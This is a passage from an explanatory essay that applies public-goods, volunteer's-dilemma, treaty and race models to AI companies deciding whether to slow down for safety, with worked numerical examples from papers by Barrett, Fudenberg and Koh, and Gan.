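Rivals' willingness to join depends on what they expect from one another. Nöldeke and Peña (2020) studied Palfrey and Rosenthal's game in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, assuming identical players who all contribute with the same probability. If the good requires more than one contributor, there is always an equilibrium in which nobody contributes, because a lone contributor would bear the cost and get nothing. In any other equilibrium of this kind, the chance of being pivotal must equal the cost of contributing divided by the contributor's own benefit. If the chance were higher, everyone would want to contribute, and if it were lower, nobody would.

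Suppose a developer that contributes to the laboratory pays a fifth of what the laboratory is worth to it. A developer's chance of being pivotal is 20% when *p* is about 24% or 76%. The laboratory has a 9% chance of opening at the lower value and a 91% chance at the higher one.

The lower equilibrium is unstable. If developers become slightly more likely to pay than 24%, each is more likely to be pivotal, which makes paying more attractive, and participation climbs towards 76%. Participation falls towards zero if they become slightly less likely to pay. A small change in expectations near 24% can therefore have a large effect on the outcome. But if the cost exceeds 37.5% of a developer's benefit, the chance of being pivotal is never high enough to justify paying, and the only equilibrium in which all developers behave alike is that nobody pays.

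Nöldeke and Peña proved that as a group grows and the threshold stays fixed, the group becomes less likely to provide the good, even in the best of these equilibria. If the laboratory still requires three contributors and the cost is still a fifth of the benefit, the probability that it opens falls from 91% with five developers to 77% with ten and 70% with twenty, approaching 64% in very large groups.

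A threshold that rises with the group makes matters worse. Suppose the laboratory always needs three-fifths of the developers to pay. A developer's highest possible chance of being pivotal is then 37.5% in a group of five, 26% in a group of ten and 18% in a group of twenty. At a cost of 20%, the group of twenty has no equilibrium of this kind in which anyone pays.

Developers that can talk to one another may not have to rely on probabilities. Palfrey and Rosenthal also found an equilibrium in which exactly the required number contribute. If three developers agree to fund the laboratory and the other two do not, each of the three has reason to pay because the laboratory needs all three contributions. Agreeing on which three will pay is still difficult, since each developer would rather be one of the two that pay nothing.

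The same outcome is an equilibrium if contributors get their money back when too few others pay. A refund removes the risk of paying for a laboratory that never opens, but contributors are still tempted to let others pay. Restraint is harder to refund because a company that pauses cannot recover the lost months. A promise to pause only after enough rivals have signed up would come closer to a refund.

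### The volunteer's dilemma

Sometimes one contributor is enough. Suppose five developers have all found the same fault in their models, and any one of them could prompt a repair by disclosing it. The developer that discloses loses *c* through bad publicity, and every developer gains *b* from the repair, with *b* greater than *c*. Diekmann (1985) analysed this type of game in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. A developer does better by disclosing if nobody else will, and by staying silent if somebody else will.

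To find the equilibrium in which all developers act alike, let *q* be the probability that each stays silent. A developer that discloses gets *b* − *c* for certain. A silent developer gets *b* unless all *N* − 1 rivals are silent too, so its expected payoff is *b*(1 − *q*ᴺ⁻¹). The two payoffs are equal when

*q*ᴺ⁻¹ = *c*/*b*

The probability that nobody discloses is *q*ᴺ, which equals (*c*/*b*) raised to the power *N*/(*N* − 1). If the cost is a fifth of the benefit, the results are as follows.

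| Developers | Chance that each one discloses | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 20 | 8% | 18% |
| Very many | Close to 0 | Close to 20% |

Adding developers makes each one less willing to act, enough that the chance of at least one acting falls slightly. Diekmann pointed out that the expected payoff in this equilibrium is no greater than what a player could secure by volunteering.

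A developer that credibly promises to disclose therefore gets *b* − *c*, the same as in this equilibrium. Its four rivals can stay silent, which raises their payoff from *b* − *c* to *b*, and the 13% chance that nobody acts disappears. This unusually good case for acting alone depends on one developer's action being enough to protect everyone.

The prediction that larger groups fail more often depends on everyone being alike and randomising in the same way. *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* (Guha, 2020) assumes some ambiguity aversion, a dislike of risks with unknown probabilities. In that model, small groups may become less reliable as they grow, but in larger groups some people always volunteer, so the good is always provided. Nöldeke and Peña also cite a model by Johnson in which each player's burden from volunteering and benefit from the good are private information. Larger groups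 get higher payoffs there, though the good may become either more or less likely. AI developers differ in reputation, customers and legal exposure, so disclosure may be much less burdensome for one of them than for the rest.

### The smallest group that gains from restraint

Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, studied either-or choices in which each person's payoff depends on how many others make the same choice. He asked how many people must hold back before they are better off than if nobody did. He called a group of at least that size viable.

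Suppose, as in the opening example, that a developer practising restraint loses 4 units and gives every developer, including itself, 1 unit. If *m* developers practise restraint, each of them gets *m* − 4 and every other developer gets *m*. With four, each gets 0 units, and with five, each gets 1, so five is the smallest viable group. As before, each of the five would gain by leaving.

With seven developers in total, the two outside the group get 5 units each. They would get only 3 each if both joined, so the restraint of the first five gives them no reason to follow. With ten developers, the remaining five could form a second viable group. They get 5 units each by staying out and would get 6 each if all ten held back. But each of them would still gain by staying out while the others held back.

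In this example, the smallest viable group is five, however many developers there are. Schelling compared such cases to shipowners paying for a lighthouse, where enough contributors can cover the cost regardless of how many others use the light. He contrasted them with limits on whaling, which depend on how many whalers stay outside the agreement. If enough vessels hunt without restriction, whalers who hold back can't benefit from doing so, no matter how many of them there are.

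Restraint in AI resembles the lighthouse case if each participating company makes its own contribution to lowering the risk and gives up the same amount whatever its rivals do. Moving computing power into testing might fit that description. A pause looks more like the whaling case, because one unrestrained company near the frontier can undo most of its effect.

### When restraint gets cheaper as others join

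Now suppose a restrained developer gains 2 units but loses 1 unit for each unrestrained rival, while an unrestrained developer gets 0. With seven developers, one that holds back alone has six unrestrained rivals and ends up with −4. If five hold back, each has two unrestrained rivals and breaks even. The sixth developer gains 1 unit by joining them, and the seventh then gains 2.

Both universal restraint and no restraint are equilibria. Schelling described the problem in such cases as getting enough people to switch together to carry the group "over the hump". After that, nobody has to be forced. His opening example was a hockey player who told *Newsweek* that he wore no helmet because the other players didn't, but that nobody would mind if the league required it. Communication may be enough if it convinces every developer that the others will hold back. Developers in the fixed-cost example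 would need enforcement, because each gains by breaking its word.

A developer's payoff and its effect on rivals depend on when it joins. The first developer to hold back loses 4 units and gives no rival a reason to follow. If four are already holding back, a fifth breaks even and gives the remaining two a reason to join, so its decision raises the number holding back from four to seven. The first developer can justify its loss only if it expects its example to bring in several others that would also lose at first.

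New companies can undo the result. Restraint is worthwhile for a developer in this example only if no more than one rival is unrestrained, so it needs three restrained rivals in a group of five and eighteen in a group of twenty. If all seven developers held back and three unrestrained newcomers entered the market, each of the seven would get −1 and would have reason to stop holding back.

Whether the last developers join also depends on whether rivals gain what restrained developers lose. The example assumes they don't. Suppose instead that each restrained developer loses 1 unit of business to each unrestrained rival. The last holdout among seven would then collect 6 units from the others by staying out and get only 2 by joining. Staying out would be better by 4 units at every level of participation, because each developer that joined would reduce the losses from restraint and increase the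 gains from staying out by the same amount.

AI development therefore fits the self-sustaining case only if the disadvantages of restraint do not become gains for holdouts. Investors' impatience with a company that moves more slowly than its rivals might not become such a gain, as it could ease once all companies slowed down. Lost customers, however, usually go to a competitor. A common rule, or customers who refuse to buy from holdouts, could reduce the holdouts' gain.

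Schelling also showed that a larger population can sometimes turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game with a good equilibrium. Suppose restraint lowers a developer's own payoff by 4 units, but each restrained developer gives 1 unit to every unrestrained developer and 1.5 to itself and every other restrained developer, perhaps because they share test results. If all developers in a group of five hold back, each gets 3.5 units and could get 4 by abandoning restraint. If all developers in a group of eight hold back, each gets 8 and would get only 7 by abandoning it. The benefit of joining grows with the number of restrained developers until it exceeds the 4 units lost. A larger group therefore helps only if the additional developers also hold back.

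### Agreements that must enforce themselves

No court or government reliably enforces treaties between sovereign states, so a treaty lasts only if no member gains by leaving it. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that such treaties can do little to improve on countries acting separately when many countries share a resource. AI companies could in principle sign contracts that courts would enforce. But Alaga and Schuett identify antitrust law as an obstacle in *Coordinated pausing*, which proposes that frontier developers all pause when one model fails a safety test.

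In the example where a developer loses 4 units through restraint and gives everyone 1, five developers could sustain an agreement. If one left, the other four would only break even. If they would then give up, the developer that left would get 0 instead of 1, so it has reason to stay. A sixth member would have no such reason, because the other five would still gain by carrying on without it. It would get 2 units inside the agreement and 5 outside, so the agreement would stop at five.

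The size of the lasting agreement depends on the cost of restraint. For a group of twenty developers, with everything else unchanged, the results are:

| Cost of restraint | Members in the lasting agreement | Gain to each developer if all twenty held back |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 18.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 |
| 19.5 | 20 | 0.5 |

When cooperation would bring the largest gains, two developers are enough to make restraint worthwhile, so the rest can leave restraint to them. All twenty join only when there is almost nothing to gain. Barrett (1999) similarly concluded in *A Theory of Full International Cooperation* that, depending on the problem, three countries may be too many for full cooperation or 200 may be few enough.

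A similar difficulty arises when members choose how much to do. The simplest version of the model in Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2012) can be applied to developers. Suppose each unit of safety effort is worth 1 to every developer, and a developer that supplies *q* units pays *q*²/2. A developer acting alone supplies 1 unit. Members of an agreement count one another's benefits, so if there are *s* members, each supplies *s* units.

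If all five developers join, each supplies 5 units of effort, for a total of 25. If one leaves, it cuts its effort to 1 unit and the remaining four cut theirs to 4 each, for a total of 17. The developer that left loses 8 units of benefit but saves 12 in costs, so it gains by leaving. In an agreement of three, a member that leaves loses 4 units of benefit and saves 4 in costs, so it has no reason to leave, and three is the largest number of members for which the agreement lasts.

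A three-member agreement raises total effort from 5 to 11 when there are five developers, and from 20 to 26 when there are twenty. The best totals for the group would be 25 and 400. A member that leaves loses only because the remaining members do somewhat less. When the best outcome requires a great deal from each member, that loss is smaller than what the member gains by reducing its own effort.

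The exact size of the stable agreement depends on the model, but other versions give similar results. In *Stable International Environmental Agreements*, Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis (2006) solved a version in which the members act first and the other countries respond. With more than four countries, the stable agreement has two, three or four members, and their welfare is close to the lowest it would be in an agreement of any size.

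These results apply to AI if developers consider only their own benefits and respond to another's departure from an agreement only by reducing their own effort. An agreement among three or four developers could still matter if only three or four were close to the frontier. If twenty could train equally dangerous models, the same agreement would leave most of the risk in place.

### A catastrophe at a known threshold

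Barrett later asked whether fear of a catastrophe could sustain a larger agreement. In the 2012 model, countries suffer an additional loss, *X*, if their combined emissions cuts fall below a threshold. Each unit of cuts also brings every country an ordinary benefit from slower climate change.

In one example, twenty countries face a threshold of 600 units, with the same ordinary benefits and costs as in the previous example. If the countries share the work equally, each cuts 30 units at a cost of 450. A country that cuts only 1 unit instead saves 449.5 in costs and loses 29 in ordinary benefits, so it comes out 420.5 ahead before counting the catastrophe. If *X* is larger than 420.5, no country wants to cut less than its share while the others cut theirs.

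Avoiding the catastrophe is then an equilibrium, but so is the outcome in which every country does little and the catastrophe happens. A treaty has to coordinate the countries on the better equilibrium, which is much easier than stopping them from breaking their promises. Suppose *X* is 500 and one country leaves. The other nineteen can reduce their combined cuts to about 567 units. The country that left would rather supply the missing 33 units than suffer the catastrophe, so it cuts more than the 30 units it would have cut as a member.

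Avoiding the catastrophe is worthwhile for the group once *X* reaches 50 per country. Between 50 and 420.5, the countries would be better off avoiding it together, but each would still gain by leaving the effort to the others. The gap exists because most of the ordinary benefit from a country's cuts goes to other countries. Without that ordinary benefit, the effort would become worthwhile for the group and for each country at the same loss, 450.

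AI would fit this case only if developers knew how much total safety effort prevents a disaster, and if falling just short caused the whole loss. Each developer would also have to lose more in the disaster than it saved by neglecting safety. That last condition is hard to meet for a company that considers only profits, because its shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth. It is easier to meet if the company's leaders also consider the harm to themselves, their families and the public.

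### A catastrophe at an unknown threshold

Uncertainty about the size of the loss makes little difference in Barrett's model, because countries can use the expected loss instead. Uncertainty about the threshold is much more damaging. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 550 and 650 units, reducing effort by one unit within that range raises the chance of catastrophe by only 1 percentage point. Each country can then save money by doing slightly less, at a small added risk.

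To reach the safe end of the range and rule out a catastrophe, the twenty countries must cut 650 units in total, or 32.5 each. The last unit costs a country about 32.5 and brings it 1 unit of ordinary benefit, so the 1-point reduction in risk must be worth at least 31.5. A country will therefore do its full share only if the loss, *X*, is at least 3,150, compared with 420.5 when the threshold is known. If the range is only 590 to 610, *X* must be at least 590. The group as a whole does better by eliminating the risk than by ignoring it once *X* reaches about 78 in the wider range and 55 in the narrower one.

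Barrett's own table gives much higher requirements for eliminating the risk without enforcement, at 9,923 for the wider range and 8,703 for the narrower one. Those figures seem too high, since a single country would already lose by doing less at the smaller values of *X*. They also don't approach 420.5 as the uncertainty shrinks. Barrett and Dannenberg later predicted that cooperation succeeds when uncertainty about the threshold is below a dividing line and fails when it is above, and they report laboratory support for this.

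*Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost* considers contributors who do not know how much money a public good will require. Enough uncertainty about the cost always leads to too little funding in every equilibrium, and for some distributions of the cost, even arbitrarily little uncertainty does.

An unknown threshold can nevertheless make one contributor's extra effort more reliably useful. If everyone knows that the threshold is 600 and the total is stuck at 570, one more unit doesn't prevent the catastrophe. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 550 and 650, that unit lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point. With *X* at 1,000 for each of twenty countries, the reduction is worth 200 units to the group but only 10 to the country that contributes the extra unit. Acting alone may therefore be worthwhile for the group, even though each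 country has a strong reason to leave it to someone else.

The threshold in AI development is probably unknown. Nobody has established how much safety effort is enough, and Alaga and Schuett leave open how dangerous a model's capabilities must be to trigger a pause. Developers could agree on a particular test result as the trigger, which would make it easier to see who had kept the agreement. But a model just over the agreed line might be only slightly more dangerous than one just under it. Crossing that line would not bring the sudden loss that deters free riding in Barrett's model.

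A treaty can create a sudden loss of its own. Barrett attributes part of the Montreal Protocol's success in protecting the ozone layer to its trade restrictions, which turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem. An equivalent for AI would be a penalty as soon as a developer crossed the agreed line, such as losing access to computing power or major customers.

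## Models of competing AI developers

In the games described so far, a developer that contributes to safety loses what it spends. When developers also compete for a prize that goes to whoever finishes first, a careful developer loses part of its chance of winning to its rivals. Several economists and AI researchers have modelled such races. In all of their models, developers can end up taking more risk than they would choose together, but the models differ on what rivals do when one developer slows down.

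### When only the winner's safety matters

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team can go faster by skimping on safety. A team's score reflects both its skill and the precautions it skips. The team with the highest score wins, and the risk of disaster depends on how careful that team was. As Askell and colleagues pointed out, the trade-off between safety and speed exists even if safety work contributes to progress, as long as it adds less speed than the other things a company could buy with the same money.

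*Racing to the precipice* concludes that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, the danger also rises when the teams know more about one another.

In a simplified version of the race, each developer's skill is a random number between 0 and 1. Each developer chooses a safety level, also between 0 and 1, and its score is its skill minus that level. The developer with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Developers care only about winning without a disaster, and none knows anyone's skill, including its own.

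Each of *N* developers then has a 1/*N* chance of winning, and adding a small amount to its safety level lowers that chance by the same amount. The best balance is a safety level of 1/*N*. The last column of the table shows what happens if one developer adds 0.1 to its safety level and the others do not respond.

| Developers | Safety level each chooses | Risk of disaster | Risk if one adds 0.1 |
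|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 50% | 46.0% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 80% | 78.8% |
| 20 | 0.05 | 95% | 94.9% |

One developer's extra care achieves little in a large group because it matters only if that developer wins, and the extra care makes winning less likely. The careful developer's chance of winning falls from 20% to 12% in the group of five, and from 5% to 0.6% in the group of twenty.

If all the developers know one another's skill, the runner-up can win only by dropping its precautions, so the leader can stay ahead with a safety level equal to its lead in skill, but no higher. The average lead is a third with two developers and a sixth with five, so the average risk is 67% and 83%, respectively, compared with 50% and 80% when nobody knows anyone's skill.

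In this version, extra safety can increase the risk of disaster. If the leader is ahead by a third and commits to a safety level of 0.4, the runner-up can win with a safety level just under 0.07, which raises the risk from 67% to about 93%. A leader can lower the risk by being more careful only if the added safety stays within its lead, just as a pause delays the frontier by at most the length of the leader's lead.

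### Short races and long ones

In Armstrong and his co-authors' model, developers work out their best strategy. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, used evolutionary game theory, in which developers tend to copy whatever is working for others. A careful developer in their race spends resources on precautions and moves at speed 1. A careless one skips the precautions and moves at a higher speed, *s*, but with probability *p* it suffers a setback that wipes out its gains. Han and colleagues report similar results when the setback also harms the other developers.

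In a short race, the final prize matters far more than any income along the way. Two careful developers share the prize. Two careless ones also share it and get it *s* times as quickly, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − *p*. Both are better off being careful if *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

Careful behaviour has to pass a harder test before it spreads. Suppose a developer's rival is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful developer gets half the prize from a careful rival and nothing from a careless one, for an average of a quarter. A careless developer gets the whole prize or half of it, for an average of three-quarters, and gets it *s* times as quickly. Carefulness therefore spreads only if 3*s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or

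*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

When carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast and the chance of a setback is between 33% and 78%, both developers would gain if both were careful, but carelessness still spreads. When the chance is below 33%, both prefer the faster race, so Han and colleagues warn that regulating it could do harm.

The conclusions also hold with more developers. Applying the same test to larger groups, and treating every possible number of careless rivals as equally likely, raises the upper boundary from 78% to 94% for five developers and 99% for twenty. A careful developer in a short race gets part of the prize only if every rival is careful too, which becomes less likely as the group grows.

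Han and colleagues also included developers that start out careful and then copy their rival's previous move. These copiers do not change the result of a short race. In a long race, where income along the way outweighs a distant prize, careful developers and copiers took over the population in a simulation with a 60% chance of a setback. Setting an example is therefore more promising when nobody expects to win soon. Other researchers have run similar games. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested people, who were more likely to choose the unsafe option when behind, and *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested language models.

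### Dividing the same resources among more developers

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive work at human level or above. In this model, spreading a fixed pool of resources over more companies shifts some of it from safety to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

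They also found a critical number of companies above which all of them race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Suppose a race has a 50% chance of ending in a disaster in which every company loses 30 units, and otherwise the winner gets 100. With two companies, each can expect 25 units from the prize and a loss of 15 from disaster, for a net gain of 10. With five, each can expect only 10 units from the prize, and the expected loss is still 15, for a net loss of 5. A company that drops out still faces the expected loss of 15 if the other four carry on, so all five stay in.

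In their model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on whether the number of companies is above or below the critical number. According to a summary by their university, UChicago Harris (2026), extra resources can improve safety when there are few companies, because each can then do more safety work alongside its capability work.

According to the same summary, if one company can convincingly commit to spending more on safety and moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. The commitment has to be convincing because the company would otherwise be tempted to speed up again.

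### Races in which developers can watch each other

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two developers that can respond to each other during the race, unlike models in which developers choose their strategy once. Each developer advances until it decides to stop, and it cannot restart. Advancing the frontier risks a disaster that would end both developers' profits. Once that risk is high enough compared with the profit from going further, each developer would prefer to stop if the other does.

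Suppose two developers reach the point where going further would bring either one more risk than profit, even if its rival stood still. If each can see immediately when the other stops, the race ends there once one stops, because the other then prefers to stop too. Knowing this, neither continues past that point. The same argument applies to more than two developers, because each stop leaves one fewer in the race until the last one also prefers to stop.

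This result depends on each developer quickly detecting when the other stops, and on trust between them. If detection is too slow, there are equilibria in which neither developer ever stops and disaster is certain. Even when detection is faster, each would rather stop second. Fudenberg and Koh also considered developers that suspect their rival might never stop, whatever happens. With too little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because it encourages each developer to wait until it sees the other stop.

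*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two developers that can slow down and speed up again. A safety threshold rises at a constant rate *g*, a fraction of the developers' top speed, and disaster can occur only while the more advanced developer is above it. Racing means going at top speed, and pacing means staying level with the threshold. A developer's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's.

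Two comparisons determine the outcome. If both developers race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If a developer paces while its rival races regardless, it gives up growth of (1 − *g*)*α*, which is more because the rival's progress no longer depends on its own choice. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, these rates are 0.5 and 1. The equilibrium then depends on how dangerous racing is:

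- If the average hazard of a race is below 0.5, lasting joint pacing is not an equilibrium of the main model.
- Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and racing all the time is not.

In the middle range, the value of slowing down alone depends on the rival's plans. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the leader is just at the safety threshold and its rival is slightly behind. If the rival will also pace once it has caught up, the leader's slowdown leads to permanent safety. If the rival will race whatever happens, the leader earns 0.3396 units of profit by slowing down, compared with 0.3448 by racing at once. A profit-maximising leader would therefore refuse to slow down, even though the loss is only about 1.5%.

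Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the two boundaries fall to 0.25 and 0.5, so a constant hazard of 0.4 that previously allowed only racing now allows pacing as well. Fudenberg and Koh treat *g* as fixed. But if one developer's published research raised it, that research would both reduce the danger directly and make it easier for both developers to hold back.

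Openness about internal progress also helps. If a developer can hide its latest models for a period *L*, it can build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival notices. In the middle range, provided the hazard never rises above the upper boundary, developers can sustain pacing only if *L* is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the company could shorten this delay. A developer that invites such evaluators in may make joint restraint possible without slowing down first.

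Their results cover two developers. With twenty, one that paces has to expect the same of nineteen others.

### What a month of delay has to achieve

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimated how much one developer's restraint would achieve compared with a rule that binds all developers. In the model, each of *N* developers chooses a constant share, *x*, of its computing power to devote to capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. The race covers a takeoff period that begins with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A developer completes this period in *T*(*x*) months.

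A catastrophe caused by any developer's AI destroys what all of them would have earned. If everyone chose the same share, the cumulative hazard over the takeoff period would be *H*(*x*), and the probability of catastrophe would be 1 − *e*⁻ᴴ. Each developer contributes one *N*th of this hazard. Its payoff is

*e*^(−[*H*(*x*₁) + … + *H*(*x*ₙ)]/*N*) × *e*^(−*rT*(*x*)) × (Π*p* + *B*)

The first factor is the probability that no catastrophe happens. The second is the discount for delay, at a monthly rate of *r*. The third is what the developer earns if there is no catastrophe, which is a fixed amount *B* plus a prize Π, representing commercial leadership, that it wins with probability *p*. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by *e*^*κ*, so speed matters more when *κ* is larger.

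Slowing down has two opposite effects on the hazard. Safety researchers learn more before AI reaches each new level of capability, but the world spends longer at each level. Gan calls the net benefit the value of a month, *V*, which is how much the cumulative hazard falls when developers take one more month. A value of 1% means it falls by 0.01. The case for restraint in this model depends on researchers using the extra time well. If they learned nothing from it, *V* would be negative and slowing down would increase the danger.

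Under a common rule, all developers take the extra month together. The hazard falls by *V*, everyone waits a month longer at a cost of *r*, and nobody's chance of winning the prize changes. The delay is worthwhile for the group if

*V* ≥ *r*

A developer that takes the extra month alone lowers the total hazard by only *V*/*N*. It also loses some of its chance of winning. When all *N* developers are level, a month's delay lowers that chance by *κ*(1/*N*)(1 − 1/*N*). Multiplying by the prize and dividing by the developer's expected earnings, Π/*N* + *B*, gives a proportional loss of *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*, where *π* = Π/(Π + *NB*) is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to earn. The developer accepts the delay only if

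*V*/*N* ≥ *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*

Multiplying both sides by *N* gives the condition for a racing developer:

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

The *Nr* term reflects free riding, because a developer bears the whole loss from waiting but counts only its own share of the benefit. The other term reflects the added effect of the prize for speed.

Gan's main example has three developers, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, *κ* of 7.5% a month and a prize worth half of the industry's value. A racing developer then requires *V* to be at least 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. A common rule requires only 0.25% a month, one thirty-third as much.

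| Three developers | Required value of a month | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing for the prize | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If speed didn't affect who won the prize, free riding would still make the developers go faster than under a common rule, but the risk would fall from 75% to 12%. That closes 91% of the gap between the original risk and the risk under a common rule. This share depends on which problem is fixed first. If each developer first counted the full danger of its own research, the risk would fall to 33%, and stopping speed from affecting who wins would then close only 39% of the original gap. The two problems make each other worse because a developer that counts only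 a third of the danger gives three times as much weight to everything it gains from speed, including the prize.

These figures come from a scenario and are not estimates of the real risk. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University and the preprint's only author, took the 18-month takeoff period and the 75% risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing developers spend 50% of their computing power on capability research, then chose *κ* to produce that result. This choice is the main reason the prize plays such a large role in the 8.3% requirement. Free riding and impatience contribute only 0.75%, so the prize has to supply the rest.

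### When one of three developers slows down alone

Gan next supposed that one of the three developers commits to a lower research share and the other two choose their best responses.

| Research share of the developer that slows | Rivals' research share | Risk if one slows | Risk if all three slow | Share of the common rule's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
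| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

In the most drastic case, the developer almost stops capability research, cutting it from 50% of its computing power to 0.06%. Its rivals cut theirs to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. A rule limiting all three developers to 0.06% would reduce the risk to 6%, so one developer acting alone achieves 27% of the reduction that all three could achieve together.

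If the rivals had stayed at 50%, the risk would still have fallen to about 61%, so their response accounts for only about 4 of the 18 percentage points of this reduction. The developer achieves less than a third of the common rule's gain because its restraint prevents a catastrophe only if neither rival independently causes one.

In the model, a developer that cuts its research to 0.06% finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to about 1%. Its overall payoff falls by only about a fifth, because it is also much more likely to survive. Each rival's payoff more than doubles, since the rival benefits from the lower risk and has one fewer serious competitor. If all three developers followed a common rule, each one's payoff would more than triple.

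Less drastic restraint only slightly reduces the developer's own payoff in this scenario. Cutting its research share from 50% to 10% lowers the risk by 7 percentage points and its payoff by less than 2%. Cutting the share to 5% lowers the risk by 10 percentage points and the payoff by about 4%. A developer that is already at its best response loses little by moving some way from it, because the better chance of survival nearly offsets the lower chance of winning. A company whose leaders gave even a little weight to other people's survival would find these steps worth taking.

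A real company might lose more than the formula predicts. The payoff counts only what a developer has at the end of the takeoff period, so it leaves out the revenue and investment a company needs along the way. A developer that falls years behind may run out of money before the period ends. But computing power that no longer goes to research can serve customers, and the formula leaves out that income too.

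The developers in this model also choose one research share and keep it for the whole period, so they cannot slow down for three months to see whether others follow, or promise to speed up again if nobody does. The 27% therefore describes a permanent commitment, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's results depend on developers observing and responding to each other. If rivals would match restraint but not start it, Gan's figures could be too low. A voluntary promise by all three developers would not hold in his model, because at 0.06% another month is worth 0.25% in reduced hazard and a racing developer requires 8.3%.

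### When rivals speed up instead

In Gan's model, when one developer slows down, its rivals do not always do the same. Each rival is now more likely to win the prize, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But unless the rival was already the favourite, a month's head start now adds more to its chance of winning, which is a reason to speed up.

For a small change in a race between equals, the reason to slow down is stronger if

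Π/*B* > *N*(*N* − 2)

Here Π/*B* is the ratio of the prize to what each developer gets whether or not it wins. With two developers, any prize is large enough. The prize must exceed 3 times *B* with three developers, 8 times with four, 15 times with five and 360 times with twenty. Equivalently, the prize must be more than (*N* − 2)/(*N* − 1) of everything the industry stands to earn, which is half with three developers and 95% with twenty.

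The condition is harder to meet in a larger group because each developer has only a small chance of winning. Most of what a developer would lose in a catastrophe is the fixed amount *B*, so a slightly better chance of winning adds little to that loss. But a head start still improves its odds by the same proportion. One developer's restraint therefore makes the contest more attractive to its rivals without giving them much more to lose.

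In Gan's main example, the prize is exactly 3 times *B*, so with three developers the two effects cancel and rivals don't respond to a small step. A large step does slow them down, because each then has nearly a one-in-two chance of winning. The value they require from a month of delay falls from 8.3% to about 7.5%, so they go only from 50% to 35%.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors' prediction that competitors will slow down is therefore most plausible when there are few developers and the winner takes nearly everything. In a market where every company earns a good profit and the leader earns somewhat more, caution by one company is more likely to encourage the others to speed up.

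### More developers in the same race

Even if rivals do not respond, a developer acting alone has less effect in a larger group. Gan varied the number of developers while keeping the prize, the fixed earnings and the technology the same. He first assumed that the total hazard at any given research share does not depend on the number of developers, so each developer in a larger group accounts for a smaller part of it.

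| Developers | Required value of a month | Research share | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

When a developer joins, each of the others counts a smaller share of the danger and has one more competitor to take the prize from. With either four or five developers, each spends everything on capability research except the 5% reserved for safety, so the risk is 81% in both cases.

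If one of the four then cuts its research to 0.06%, the other three have more reason to hurry than before but are already at their limit. By the same formula, the risk falls from 81% to about 72%, roughly an eighth of the reduction a common rule would achieve. With five developers, it falls to about 74%, less than a tenth of the common rule's reduction.

The assumption about total hazard matters because a new company near the frontier may add danger of its own. In a second version, Gan gave each developer the same hazard however many there are. Each developer then always counts its own danger to the same extent, and adding developers changes only the contest. The required value of a month is 7.5% for two developers, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five, so adding a fourth or fifth no longer makes each one race harder. The total risk still rises with every developer from one to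 five, because a catastrophe can start in more places.

### A lower risk of catastrophe

Many people consider a 75% risk far too high. Gan also ran the model with a 25% risk at full speed and noted that the median risk estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%. The surveys do not cover a rapid takeoff, which he expects to be more dangerous than AI development in general.

When the risk is 25%, a racing developer requires a month of delay to be worth 1.7%, about 7 times the threshold under a common rule. The common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Free riding also matters relatively more. Removing the prize for speed closes 69% of the gap if done first and 20% if done second, for an average of 44%, compared with 65% in the main example.

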